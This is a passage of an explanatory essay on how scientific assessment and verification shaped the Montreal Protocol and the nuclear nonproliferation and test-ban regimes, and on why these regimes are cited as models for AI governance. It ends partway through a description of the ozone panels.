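# Science and treaty design in the Montreal Protocol and nuclear nonproliferation, and their use as models for AI governance

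## The two treaty regimes and why they are cited for AI

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer (1987) has almost ended the manufacture of the chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968), or NPT, aims to keep nuclear weapons from spreading beyond the five states that had tested them by then, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check compliance. Both regimes depend on technical work that diplomats cannot do, such as measuring traces of a gas in the air or accounting for the plutonium in a factory. They depend equally on decisions that scientists have no authority to make, about who must give something up and what happens to a state that cheats. International rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would need a similar division of work, which is why these two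 regimes are cited as models.

### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. From the 1930s manufacturers put them into refrigerators, and later into spray cans and insulating foam, because they do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing. That last virtue turned out to be the problem. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they last for decades (about fifty years for CFC-11, around a century for CFC-12) and drift up into the stratosphere, where a thin scatter of ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. At that height the ultraviolet is strong enough to knock a chlorine atom off the CFC molecule. The atom then goes through a two-step cycle:

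Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, the two steps turn one ozone molecule and one loose oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine is left unchanged and can react again, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound such as hydrogen chloride. Over Antarctica, reactions on the surface of cloud particles in the polar winter turn these stable compounds back into reactive ones. When the sun returns in spring, ozone there collapses within weeks, forming the "ozone hole". Halons, which were used in fire extinguishers, contain bromine, which destroys more ozone per atom than chlorine does. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage.

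Chemists compare ozone-depleting chemicals by their ozone-depleting potential. This is the ozone loss that a kilogram of a chemical causes relative to a kilogram of CFC-11, so CFC-11 has a value of 1. The Protocol gives halon-1301 a value of 10. HCFC-22, one of the chemicals that replaced CFCs in air conditioners, has a value of 0.055.

The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to cooperate on research, share data and take "appropriate measures". It set no limit on any chemical, but it gave governments a framework for stricter agreements. The Montreal Protocol followed two and a half years later and set limits on five CFCs and three halons. Industrialised Parties (a Party is a state, or the European Union, that the treaty binds) had to hold their CFC consumption at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. "Consumption" means production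 plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by its ozone-depleting potential. A government can calculate this from factory and customs records without tracking individual products such as refrigerators. Developing countries with low use per head got ten extra years, and since the early 1990s a Multilateral Fund has paid for much of their conversion away from the controlled chemicals.

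The Parties later tightened the halving to a complete phase-out, and every member state of the United Nations has joined. In November 2026 the Parties held their yearly decision-making conference, the Meeting of the Parties, in Kigali. Executive secretary Meg Seki said there that 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that services the treaty. Most of what remains is HCFCs in developing countries. The ozone layer will take decades longer to recover because CFCs already in the air keep releasing chlorine. In Kigali the Parties also agreed on US$695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, $360 million of it new and the rest carried over. Part of the money will go to cutting hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Parties are reducing these under the Kigali Amendment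 of 2016.

### Nuclear weapons

The NPT is an unequal bargain between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections to verify this. In return, these states get access to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the nuclear-weapon states undertake under Article VI to negotiate towards disarmament. The disarmament commitment is much weaker than the promise not to acquire weapons, because it has no deadline and no inspections.

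The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970. It has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, all have nuclear weapons. The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

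The IAEA is eleven years older than the NPT and has its own statute and members, though newcomers often mistake it for the treaty's secretariat. According to Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, the agency grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, and governments set it up in 1957 to promote civil nuclear energy and keep it out of military programmes. The NPT then gave the agency a much larger job by requiring each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a safeguards agreement with it. Safeguards are the accounting and inspection by which the IAEA checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Afina and Lewis judge the record extraordinarily successful, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception. They also count North Korea as the one case in which the agency found a violation and did not help to reverse it.

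A separate treaty, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996), bans all nuclear explosions, but it cannot enter into force until 44 particular states ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO (2026), counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, the latest from Tonga in July 2026. Although the treaty is not in force, the CTBTO already operates 307 of a planned 337 monitoring facilities, which detect seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. States have also largely stopped testing,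 with fewer than 12 explosions in the past three decades out of more than 2,000 since 1945, though the United States and Russia both threatened to resume in late 2025.

The NPT's members review the treaty every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. On 22 May 2026, after four weeks in New York and four drafts, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces the failure largely to one paragraph, which said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the paragraph. Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. This was the third failure in a row. In 2022 Russia objected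 to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, and in 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

The NPT remains in force despite the failed review conference, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out afterwards while urging members to take three failures "very seriously". The next review will be in 2031. Other developments probably pose a greater danger. New START, the last treaty with binding limits on American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in September 2025, and its parliament is considering bills to leave the NPT and is ready to pass one quickly if the leadership decides to. Euronews'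 *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) had reported debate on the same step ten days earlier. However, in a joint declaration on 19 November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* welcomes the declaration but calls its language modest and non-committal.

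### Who answers which question

Some of the questions that arise under these treaties are factual, such as how much ozone a tonne of CFC-12 destroys or how much plutonium a bomb needs. The answers depend on evidence, and scientists are the people competent to weigh it.

Other questions are about what is feasible, such as whether the makers of asthma inhalers can do without CFCs within five years, and at what price, or whether an inspector can measure the plutonium flowing through a large plant closely enough to notice that a bomb's worth is missing. Engineers have the knowledge needed to answer these questions, and many of them work for the industry that the rule would constrain.

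Governments decide what should be done, since measurement can't settle that and only they can bind their states. They decide how much extra skin cancer is tolerable, who pays for the new factories, and whether a state with gaps in its records deserves sanctions or more time.

In practice, scientific and technical judgments get mixed with political and economic ones. A scientist who calls some level of exposure "safe" has already decided how much harm is acceptable. An engineer protecting an employer may say a change is impossible when it is only expensive. A government that does not want to pay to meet a limit may find it easier to dispute the measurements than to admit this. Much of the design of both regimes is meant to prevent these substitutions, or at least to make them visible.

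The work involves four functions. Assessment establishes what experts know and what is technically possible. Rule-making turns some of that into obligations. Verification establishes whether a state is meeting them, and judgement is the decision on whether it has complied, along with any consequences. Quite different bodies carry out these functions in the two regimes.

| Function | Ozone regime | Nuclear regime |
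|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Three standing expert panels report to the Parties | No standing panel under the NPT; IAEA staff and national laboratories supply the expertise |
| Rule-making | The Meeting of the Parties, every year | The treaty text of 1968; review conferences can add political commitments |
| Verification | Parties report their own figures; scientists independently measure the atmosphere | IAEA inspectors check material and records on site |
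| Judgement | The Meeting of the Parties, on the advice of a committee of ten Parties | The IAEA's Board of Governors (35 states), which can refer a case to the UN Security Council |

Verification and judgement are separate, as Iran's case shows. Inspectors can report that they found uranium where a state had declared none, but only the Board of Governors can declare the state in non-compliance, as it did with Iran. At the 2026 conference, many states wanted the final document to express concern about that finding. The first draft mentioned non-compliance but the last did not, although the inspectors' evidence had not changed between drafts.

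### How the comparison with AI began

Scholars compared AI to nuclear technology for years before politicians did. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. They include Katja Grace's 2015 study of the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret before the bomb existed, and a 2021 work by Simon Chesterman that used the IAEA as a model for an AI agency.

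The idea reached a much wider public on 22 May 2023, when OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*. In it, three of the company's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely developers deployed a model. The three leaders thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make this practical. Companies could start voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. Models below the threshold would need no licences or audits, and the agency would let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say.

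They wrote about superintelligence, by which they meant future systems far more capable than even human-level AI. Much of the later debate is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some definitions also mention danger. Hatz, for example, uses the term for highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities. Foundation models are trained on very broad data and can be used for many tasks. Which models count as frontier changes constantly as developers release more capable ones. One way to draw a line is a compute threshold, a limit or trigger based on the amount of computation a developer uses to train or run a model.

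Three weeks after OpenAI's post, UN Secretary-General António Guterres took up the nuclear model. Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023) quotes him as "favorable" to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, which, according to Fortune (2023), appealed to him because it is knowledge-based and has some regulatory powers. On 18 July, at the Security Council's first debate on AI, he welcomed calls for a new UN body and named the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as possible models alongside the IAEA (Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*).

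The Montreal Protocol was not on that list, but its scientific panels do work similar to the IPCC's. The IPCC assesses research for governments and sets no limits on anyone. The ozone panels work inside a treaty whose members have repeatedly changed binding limits after reading the panels' findings, so the Protocol is the natural case to study for anyone who wants scientific findings on AI to lead to rules.

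Academic surveys followed the politics. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos catalogued proposals for international AI institutions in 2023, and Hatz sorts the nuclear-inspired literature by the problem it addresses: the early development of a transformative technology, security strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz finds that nuclear models dominate where the concern is catastrophe or international security. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, borrows from product safety law. The dispute over whether an "IAEA for AI" could work dates from the summer of 2023, when Afina and Lewis published their case against it five weeks after OpenAI's post.

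## Agreeing on the facts before negotiating

The ozone and nuclear test-ban negotiators both consulted scientists before bargaining. In April 1987, seven atmospheric scientists met for two days in Würzburg, West Germany, and settled a dispute that had been holding up the ozone talks. In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West took seven weeks to agree on how to police a ban on nuclear tests, but new data undid their agreement within five months.

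### From a hypothesis to a negotiation

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that chlorine from CFCs would destroy stratospheric ozone. They worked this out from laboratory chemistry and production figures, before anyone had observed any loss.

The danger was hard to quantify. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual ozone loss from continued CFC emissions at about 7 per cent in 1976, 16.5 per cent in 1979, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. The estimates changed because laboratories kept remeasuring the rates of the relevant reactions, and a new value for one rate could double or halve the predicted loss. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, when the estimates were high, but the lower estimates that followed weakened the case for further action.

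The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and NASA then organised a joint assessment, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, by about 150 scientists from several countries. Until then, governments could pick whichever national assessment suited them. The joint assessment found that the amounts of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in the air had almost doubled in ten years although production had barely grown, which made it harder to argue for waiting. These gases last for decades, so they build up even when production is steady.

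By then, diplomats had already decided to negotiate. According to *ozone diplomacy* (2019), an essay that draws on a book by the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, the United States and its allies introduced a resolution at the last moment of the Vienna conference in March 1985. It authorised the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to hold a workshop on the science and the costs, and then to reopen talks with 1987 as the target for a binding protocol. European industry opposed it.

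Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly 40 per cent since the 1960s, a decline unlike anything models had predicted.

### Würzburg

By February 1987 the delegations disagreed about the science. The American delegation had brought a forecast that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had produced with one simplified model. Other delegations could not tell how reliable it was, because nobody had run the same assumptions through a different model. European and American delegates left with quite different predictions. UNEP's executive director, Mostafa Tolba, feared that governments would use the dispute as an excuse to do nothing, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987).

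UNEP therefore invited modellers to Würzburg on 9 and 10 April. Four of the seven scientists were American and the others came from Belgium, Norway and Britain. Their task was narrow. The chairman of the talks, the Austrian diplomat Winfried Lang, had drafted an article on control measures that left the important numbers open. UNEP and Lang drew up nine cases from it, and the EPA worked out what each would mean for emissions, year by year. The modellers used one fast, simplified model for the bulk of the runs and checked it against four fuller models on four of the cases. UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer* (1987) gives the inputs in full. For CFC-11, of which the world emitted 298 million kilograms in 1985, some of them look like this:

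| Limit on industrialised countries | Share of their use that complies | World CFC-11 emissions in 2050 (million kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at 1986 level | 80% | 990 |
| Freeze at 1986 level | 100% | 834 |
| Cut by 25% | 80% | 901 |
| Cut by 50% | 80% | 844 |
| Cut by 50% | 100% | 657 |

Emissions more than double even in the last row, because the EPA assumed that use in developing countries would keep growing for decades. The second and fourth rows are almost equal, so for this chemical, bringing in the last fifth of industrialised users would lower projected emissions about as much as halving the limit. This gave some support to the European Community's argument in Geneva that deep cuts were pointless if they drove large producers away from the treaty.

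The five models projected a global ozone loss of 6.1 to 10.2 per cent by 2050 if industrialised countries froze only CFC-11 and CFC-12, with 80 per cent compliance. With a true worldwide freeze at 1990 levels that also covered CFC-113 and two halons, the projected loss stayed below 2 per cent. Across the cases compared, the models' results differed by no more than a factor of two.

The scientists were cautious about this agreement. Their models shared much of the same chemistry, so a mistake in it would shift all the results together, and nobody had adequately validated any of the models against the real atmosphere. The scientists called the choice of emission scenario the largest uncertainty. But the delegates had to choose between options, and an error that affected every option in much the same way would distort the ranking of the options less than the forecast for each one.

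Seventeen days later Tolba told the next negotiating session in Geneva that governments could no longer oppose regulation on the ground that scientists disagreed. The argument then shifted to future sales of refrigerators and foam. In the session's scientific working group, representatives of the European CFC industry disputed the assumed growth rates and developing countries' assumed share of CFC use. An EPA official replied that growth was probably underestimated. Japan's delegate complained that nobody had invited Japan to Würzburg and said its own expert would have to examine the results. A small meeting can settle a question quickly, but countries left out of it may want to check the results themselves.

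The science directly affected which chemicals the treaty covers. The Community's offer applied only to CFC-11 and CFC-12. The working group calculated that these two caused about 70 per cent of the predicted ozone loss, and that CFC-113, a solvent whose use was growing fast, already caused another 12 per cent. It also noted that manufacturers could switch to other long-lived CFCs if the treaty left them out, and it recommended treating the long-lived chemicals as a group. The working group also drew up a list of ozone-depleting potentials. For halon-1301, the two models at Würzburg had given values of 8 and 11.4, and the working group provisionally recommended 10, the value the Protocol uses.

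No calculation determined how deep the cut should be. Tolba wanted production to fall by a fifth every two years and reach zero by 2000. The United States wanted to eliminate nearly all emissions in steps. The European Community offered 20 per cent, and Switzerland proposed 50 per cent within five years. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that the session ended with agreement in principle on a freeze in 1990 and a 20 per cent cut by 1992, which American experts thought too weak. The United States had not settled its own position either. A government paper from May 1987, now in the Reagan Library (1987), lists the scope of chemicals, the stringency and timing of a freeze, and sanctions among the issues still open. The 50 per cent cut in the treaty that delegates signed in September lay between the American and European positions.

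### What nobody knew at signature

When delegates signed the Protocol on 16 September 1987, scientists had three competing explanations for the ozone hole: chlorine reacting on the surface of ice clouds, a change in the winds that was bringing up ozone-poor air from below, and nitrogen compounds that the active sun had produced around 1980. They had also not established that ozone was declining over the rest of the world.

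On the day of the signing, a NASA research plane flew south from Punta Arenas, Chile, as part of an aircraft campaign and crossed the edge of the ozone hole. Its instruments recorded a steep rise in chlorine monoxide, the ClO that takes part in the ozone-destroying cycle, where ozone dropped. The wind and solar theories could not easily explain this pattern.

In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists convened by NASA and other agencies, published its findings. After correcting and reanalysing the records of ground stations and satellites, it found that ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north, which covers most of Europe and the United States, had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent between 1969 and 1986, with larger losses in winter. It also concluded that chlorine from man-made chemicals was the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. Within days DuPont, the largest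 CFC manufacturer, said it would stop making the chemicals. Most people remember this evidence as the reason for the treaty, but it arrived six months after the treaty was signed, in time for the Parties' decision in 1990 to tighten the limits.

### Did science force the treaty?

The decision to negotiate a protocol came before the publication of the 1985 paper reporting the ozone hole, and the Würzburg report does not discuss the hole. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* tells the popular story, in which leaders and scientists "sprang into action" after the hole was discovered. The foreword to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2018) credits the 1974 and 1985 papers with setting off both ozone treaties, but only the 1974 paper came early enough to have done so.

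Benedick's *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) gives a different account. He says the negotiators deliberately set the ozone hole aside because nobody could explain it, and accepted real costs based on a theory, before there was proof of damage. The West German delegate argued similarly in Geneva that proof of harm to health would probably come only when it was too late to act. On this view, the treaty was a decision about how to behave under uncertainty. Benedick was describing a success he had taken part in, which may have biased him, but the official record of the April session supports what he says about the uncertainty.

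The political scientist Peter Haas gives experts a larger role in "Banning Chlorofluorocarbons" (1992). He attributes the outcome to an "epistemic community", a network of specialists who share beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials at UNEP, the EPA and the State Department accepted the Molina–Rowland hypothesis early. Governments in which they had influence, such as the US, pressed for controls, while those in which they had little, such as Britain, France and Japan, resisted. The Würzburg meeting looks like the work of such a network. UNEP called it, the EPA supplied the scenarios, and NASA's Robert Watson, who had led the 1985 assessment, attended.

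Karen Litfin objects in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that this account treats knowledge as more settled and scientists as more united than they were. Many of the scientists avoided recommending policy. In Litfin's account, much of the influence belonged to "knowledge brokers", officials who chose how to present the findings. For example, they talked about the total chlorine in the stratosphere, which rises under almost any weak limit, instead of the disputed forecasts of ozone loss. Litfin also thinks the ozone hole mattered greatly, even though it was officially excluded from the negotiations, because it made the frightening scenarios believable.

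In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson emphasizes the importance of assessment as an institution. Individual findings had very little influence on governments for a decade. They began to have more when a body that no government could easily dismiss combined them in one statement. Even then, it took officials with a strategy to turn that statement into limits.

Parson's account fits the Würzburg meeting best. In two days, the modellers removed one reason for delay without discovering anything new about the atmosphere, and the talks then progressed on scope and on a first cut. Litfin's claim about the ozone hole is harder to test because delegates had agreed not to argue from it, so the minutes would show little of its effect. But the claim helps explain why governments accepted a precaution in 1987 that they had avoided for years, when the theory was similar.

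### Feasible in 1946, and refused

Scientists had already agreed about nuclear control once, but their agreement had no effect. In 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, whose Scientific and Technical Committee included Soviet and American members. That September the committee reported that it found no basis in the available scientific facts for supposing that effective control was technologically unfeasible. It added that it was not discussing political feasibility.

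The technical case was that an authority could hope to track bomb production by tracking uranium from the mine onwards. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) set out that uranium and thorium were the only known raw materials for nuclear fuel, and that peaceful and military uses shared much of the same processing.

The political talks were already failing before the committee finished its work. In June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, had proposed an international authority with penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. According to a history by Y-12, the American nuclear plant at Oak Ridge, the Soviet Union found this totally unacceptable, and Andrei Gromyko countered with a ban on possessing, making or using atomic weapons. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. American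 instructions published by the US State Department required satisfactory controls before any disclosure of specialised technology, while the Soviet Union wanted the United States, then the only country with bombs, to give them up before inspections began. The Commission endorsed the scientific findings in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The talks produced no agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

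### The Conference of Experts, 1958

Twelve years later, the superpowers were discussing a narrower question, a ban on nuclear tests. Radioactive fallout had made atmospheric tests unpopular. President Eisenhower proposed that experts first study how to detect violations. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a test ban was a political matter, but then agreed. The two sides never settled the purpose of the meeting. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, show that the Soviets considered it a formality before a treaty, while the Americans saw it as a way to find out whether a treaty was possible.

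The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958 and spent its first two days arguing over its agenda. The Soviet delegates wanted a promise that testing would end if the conference succeeded, according to *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account by the CIA scientist Scoville. The Western side insisted on a purely technical agenda and got it.

Explosions in the air and the oceans were fairly easy to detect from their sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion may release no debris, leaving only seismic waves, which are hard to tell from those of an earthquake. The experts relied on a method called first motion. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, and at some stations the ground first moves down. The delegates agreed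 that at least five well-placed stations had to record this first movement clearly.

The number of stations depended on the smallest explosion the network had to identify. For one kiloton (the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT) the Americans calculated about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, who led the British team, suggested a compromise built around five kilotons, and both sides accepted it:

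- 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about ten seismometers and some 30 specialists, plus about ten ships;
- identification of 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion;
- inspection on the spot for the rest, which the experts put at between 20 and 100 events a year.

They left open who could order an inspection. The West wanted every suspicious event to trigger one, and the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto.

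Eisenhower welcomed the result the day after the conference closed and offered to negotiate on the basis of the experts' report. Scoville thought the planned system was enough to deter secret tests above one kiloton, as long as inspectors could visit suspicious sites. But when the experts made their estimates for underground explosions, only one fully contained underground nuclear test had taken place, the 1.7-kiloton RAINIER shot in Nevada in September 1957.

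### How the agreement came apart

The United States fired another test series, HARDTACK II, underground in October 1958. On 5 January 1959 the chief US negotiator told the Soviet delegate that the network would reliably identify explosions only from about 20 kilotons, not five. First motion was harder to read than the experts had assumed, and an explosion of a given size seemed to make a weaker signal. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so an explosion with a weaker signal resembles many more earthquakes. The air force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress to expect 700 to 3,000 confusing events a year, where the conference had expected 100 at most. Only two of the eight HARDTACK II explosions had produced data good enough for such estimates.

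Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, then calculated that setting off an explosion in a large enough underground cavity, or "big hole", would squeeze the surrounding rock elastically without crushing it, and might weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. An American panel under Lloyd Berkner thought a tenfold reduction in apparent size was more likely, and also recommended 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten. When Latter and the physicist Hans Bethe presented the theory in Geneva late in 1959, the Soviet scientists seemed stunned that anyone thought them capable of cheating on such a scale. They accepted the theory but said nobody had shown that it worked in practice.

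The Soviet side had refused to consider the HARDTACK II data because the seismometers were not the type the conference had specified. It also made some better criticisms, pointing out that fewer than 30 stations had calibrated instruments good enough to give a magnitude, and that the American averages included stations 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves. The working group could not write a joint conclusion and attached three national statements instead.

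The later history is hard on the pessimists. American experts at the time converted yield *Y*, in kilotons, into seismic magnitude *m* with roughly this formula:

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log₁₀ Y

In 1960 the United States proposed limiting underground tests to magnitude 4.75, which by this formula corresponds to about 19 kilotons. Data from many more Nevada explosions later gave m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y, which puts the same magnitude at about 10 kilotons. At the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan the relation is m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y, which puts it at only 2.5 kilotons. So the limit would have restricted the Soviet Union far more than the Americans believed. Romney had also estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, but Richards and Zavales give the true number as approximately zero.

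The doubts of 1959 had some merit, though. In December 1961 the Americans fired a three-kiloton nuclear device about 350 metres down in New Mexico salt. The signal was stronger than expected, but seismologists using the standard methods would have classified the explosion as an earthquake. They placed it some 130 kilometres deep and outside the area that the Soviet proposal would have opened to inspectors.

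Seismology was not the only obstacle. In February 1959 the Soviet delegate was rejecting international staff for control posts even in India, Sweden and Mexico, according to the press report *Deadlock at Geneva* in Papers Past. By early 1963 the dispute over inspections on Soviet soil had narrowed to their number. Kennedy proposed eight to ten a year, and Khrushchev two or three. Seismologists could not settle the question, because the answer depended on how much risk of cheating each government would accept. That summer the governments banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. More than 1,500 underground tests followed over the next three decades.

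### Twenty years of rehearsal

After another one-off meeting of experts in 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, were convinced that such meetings would never lead to anything concrete. They proposed a standing group with a clear mandate from governments, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by an Italian member of the group. The disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) on 22 July 1976. American and Soviet seismologists took part, along with colleagues from India, Japan, Egypt and many other countries.

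Governments asked the Group to specify the stations, communication links and data centres of an international seismic network, not to judge whether a test ban was desirable or how many inspections would be enough. The Group divided the data into two levels. Level I was a short summary of each signal, with details such as its arrival time and strength, which a station could send by telex. Level II was the full recording, many times larger, which other countries could request for events that interested them.

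The Group then ran three trials. In 1984 stations exchanged Level I data over the telegraph circuits used by weather services. In 1991 the Group added full recordings and ran four experimental data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area. The third trial started in January 1995 with a single prototype centre in Virginia, and more than 50 countries contributed stations, data or staff. Analysts there catalogued 99,212 events. The centre ran until 2000, and its software went to the test-ban organisation in Vienna.

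For most of this time there was no treaty in prospect. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), by the London research organisation VERTIC, attributes the Group's success partly to that distance, since the research did not depend on how negotiations were going. The formal tie to the disarmament conference also helped, because it gave governments a reason to pay for stations and tests. So did continuity. Dahlman chaired the Group from 1983 until it finished in 1996, and *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, notes that Frode Ringdal was its scientific secretary for all twenty years. In 1984, when relations between Washington and Moscow were bad, the members adopted their third report unanimously, as Dahlman told the Conference on Disarmament (1984).

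The end of the Cold War and a series of testing moratoriums did much more to produce the treaty than the Group's preparation, and the Group waited almost eighteen years for full negotiations to begin in 1994. Under the mandate for those talks, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, negotiators were to take the Group's work into account. The seismic part of the treaty's monitoring system, with 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations, developed directly from the trials. Ringdal (1996) judged seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four detection methods and gave the Group most of the credit. Although this was praise for Ringdal's own work, the comparison is fair, because the other methods had not had two decades of joint trials.

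### Why one agreement lasted and another did not

The 1958 experts committed to an absolute figure, 90 per cent identification at five kilotons, when they had data from only one explosion, so a single new test series could overturn it. The comparison of options at Würzburg was harder to overturn, and the Group of Scientific Experts could revise its design after each trial without anyone accusing it of going back on a deal.

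Experts in 1958 and 1959 also drifted from measuring a network's performance to judging whether it was good enough. Richards and Zavales see this as a lasting fault of test-ban debates, since what counts as enough is a political question. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, argue more generally that expert bodies keep their credibility when they assess and leave regulation to others. The ozone scientists partly departed from this approach by recommending which chemicals to regulate together, but they supported the recommendation with calculations and left the size of the cut to the delegates.

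Sharing data also helped. The Würzburg modellers all used the same emission tables, so when their results differed they could look for the reason in the models. In the test-ban talks, each side brought its own measurements and distrusted the other's. Soviet scientists reported in 1960 that 660 tonnes of TNT fired underground in Kirgizia had produced surprisingly strong seismic waves. This was an early hint that signals vary by region, but Latter would not accept the result without confirming details. In the Group's trials, by contrast, stations in both blocs sent their records to all participants in an agreed format.

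The seismologists had to allow for a government that might try to hide a nuclear test, a problem that the ozone scientists studying chlorine did not face and that better procedure could not have solved. The Group's three large trials showed that a worldwide network could detect and locate events and share the results quickly. But the trials used mainly natural earthquakes, so they could not show how the network would perform against a state that was trying to muffle an explosion.

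## How the ozone panels are staffed and instructed

UNEP had to improvise the Würzburg meeting when the talks were stuck, but the Protocol that governments signed five months later made such consultation routine. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6* requires the Parties to assess the treaty's limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using the scientific, environmental, technical and economic information then available. At least a year before each review, the Parties must convene panels of experts and decide who sits on them and what their task is. The panels then have a year to report.

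The Parties must carry out the assessment, and the panels supply the information. A government that prefers to keep the existing limits cannot prevent the periodic review, but the article does not require any Party to change a limit afterwards.

### Four panels, then three

At their first meeting, in 1989, the Parties endorsed four panels, for science, environmental effects, technology and economics (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision I/3*). The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI* gives the panels' detailed instructions. The scientists had to write four chapters of 50 to 100 pages each and a ten-page summary that policymakers could use. The engineers had to explore every option for doing without CFCs and halons in refrigeration, foams, solvents, aerosols and fire-fighting, and the economists had to estimate the costs and benefits. A working group of governments, rather than the panels, would then merge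 the four reports and draft recommendations.

The technical and economic panels merged in 1990, which was sensible, since whether a substitute is feasible usually depends on its price. The three panels that remain are:

- the Scientific Assessment Panel, which covers the state of the ozone layer, the gases that affect it and the links with climate;
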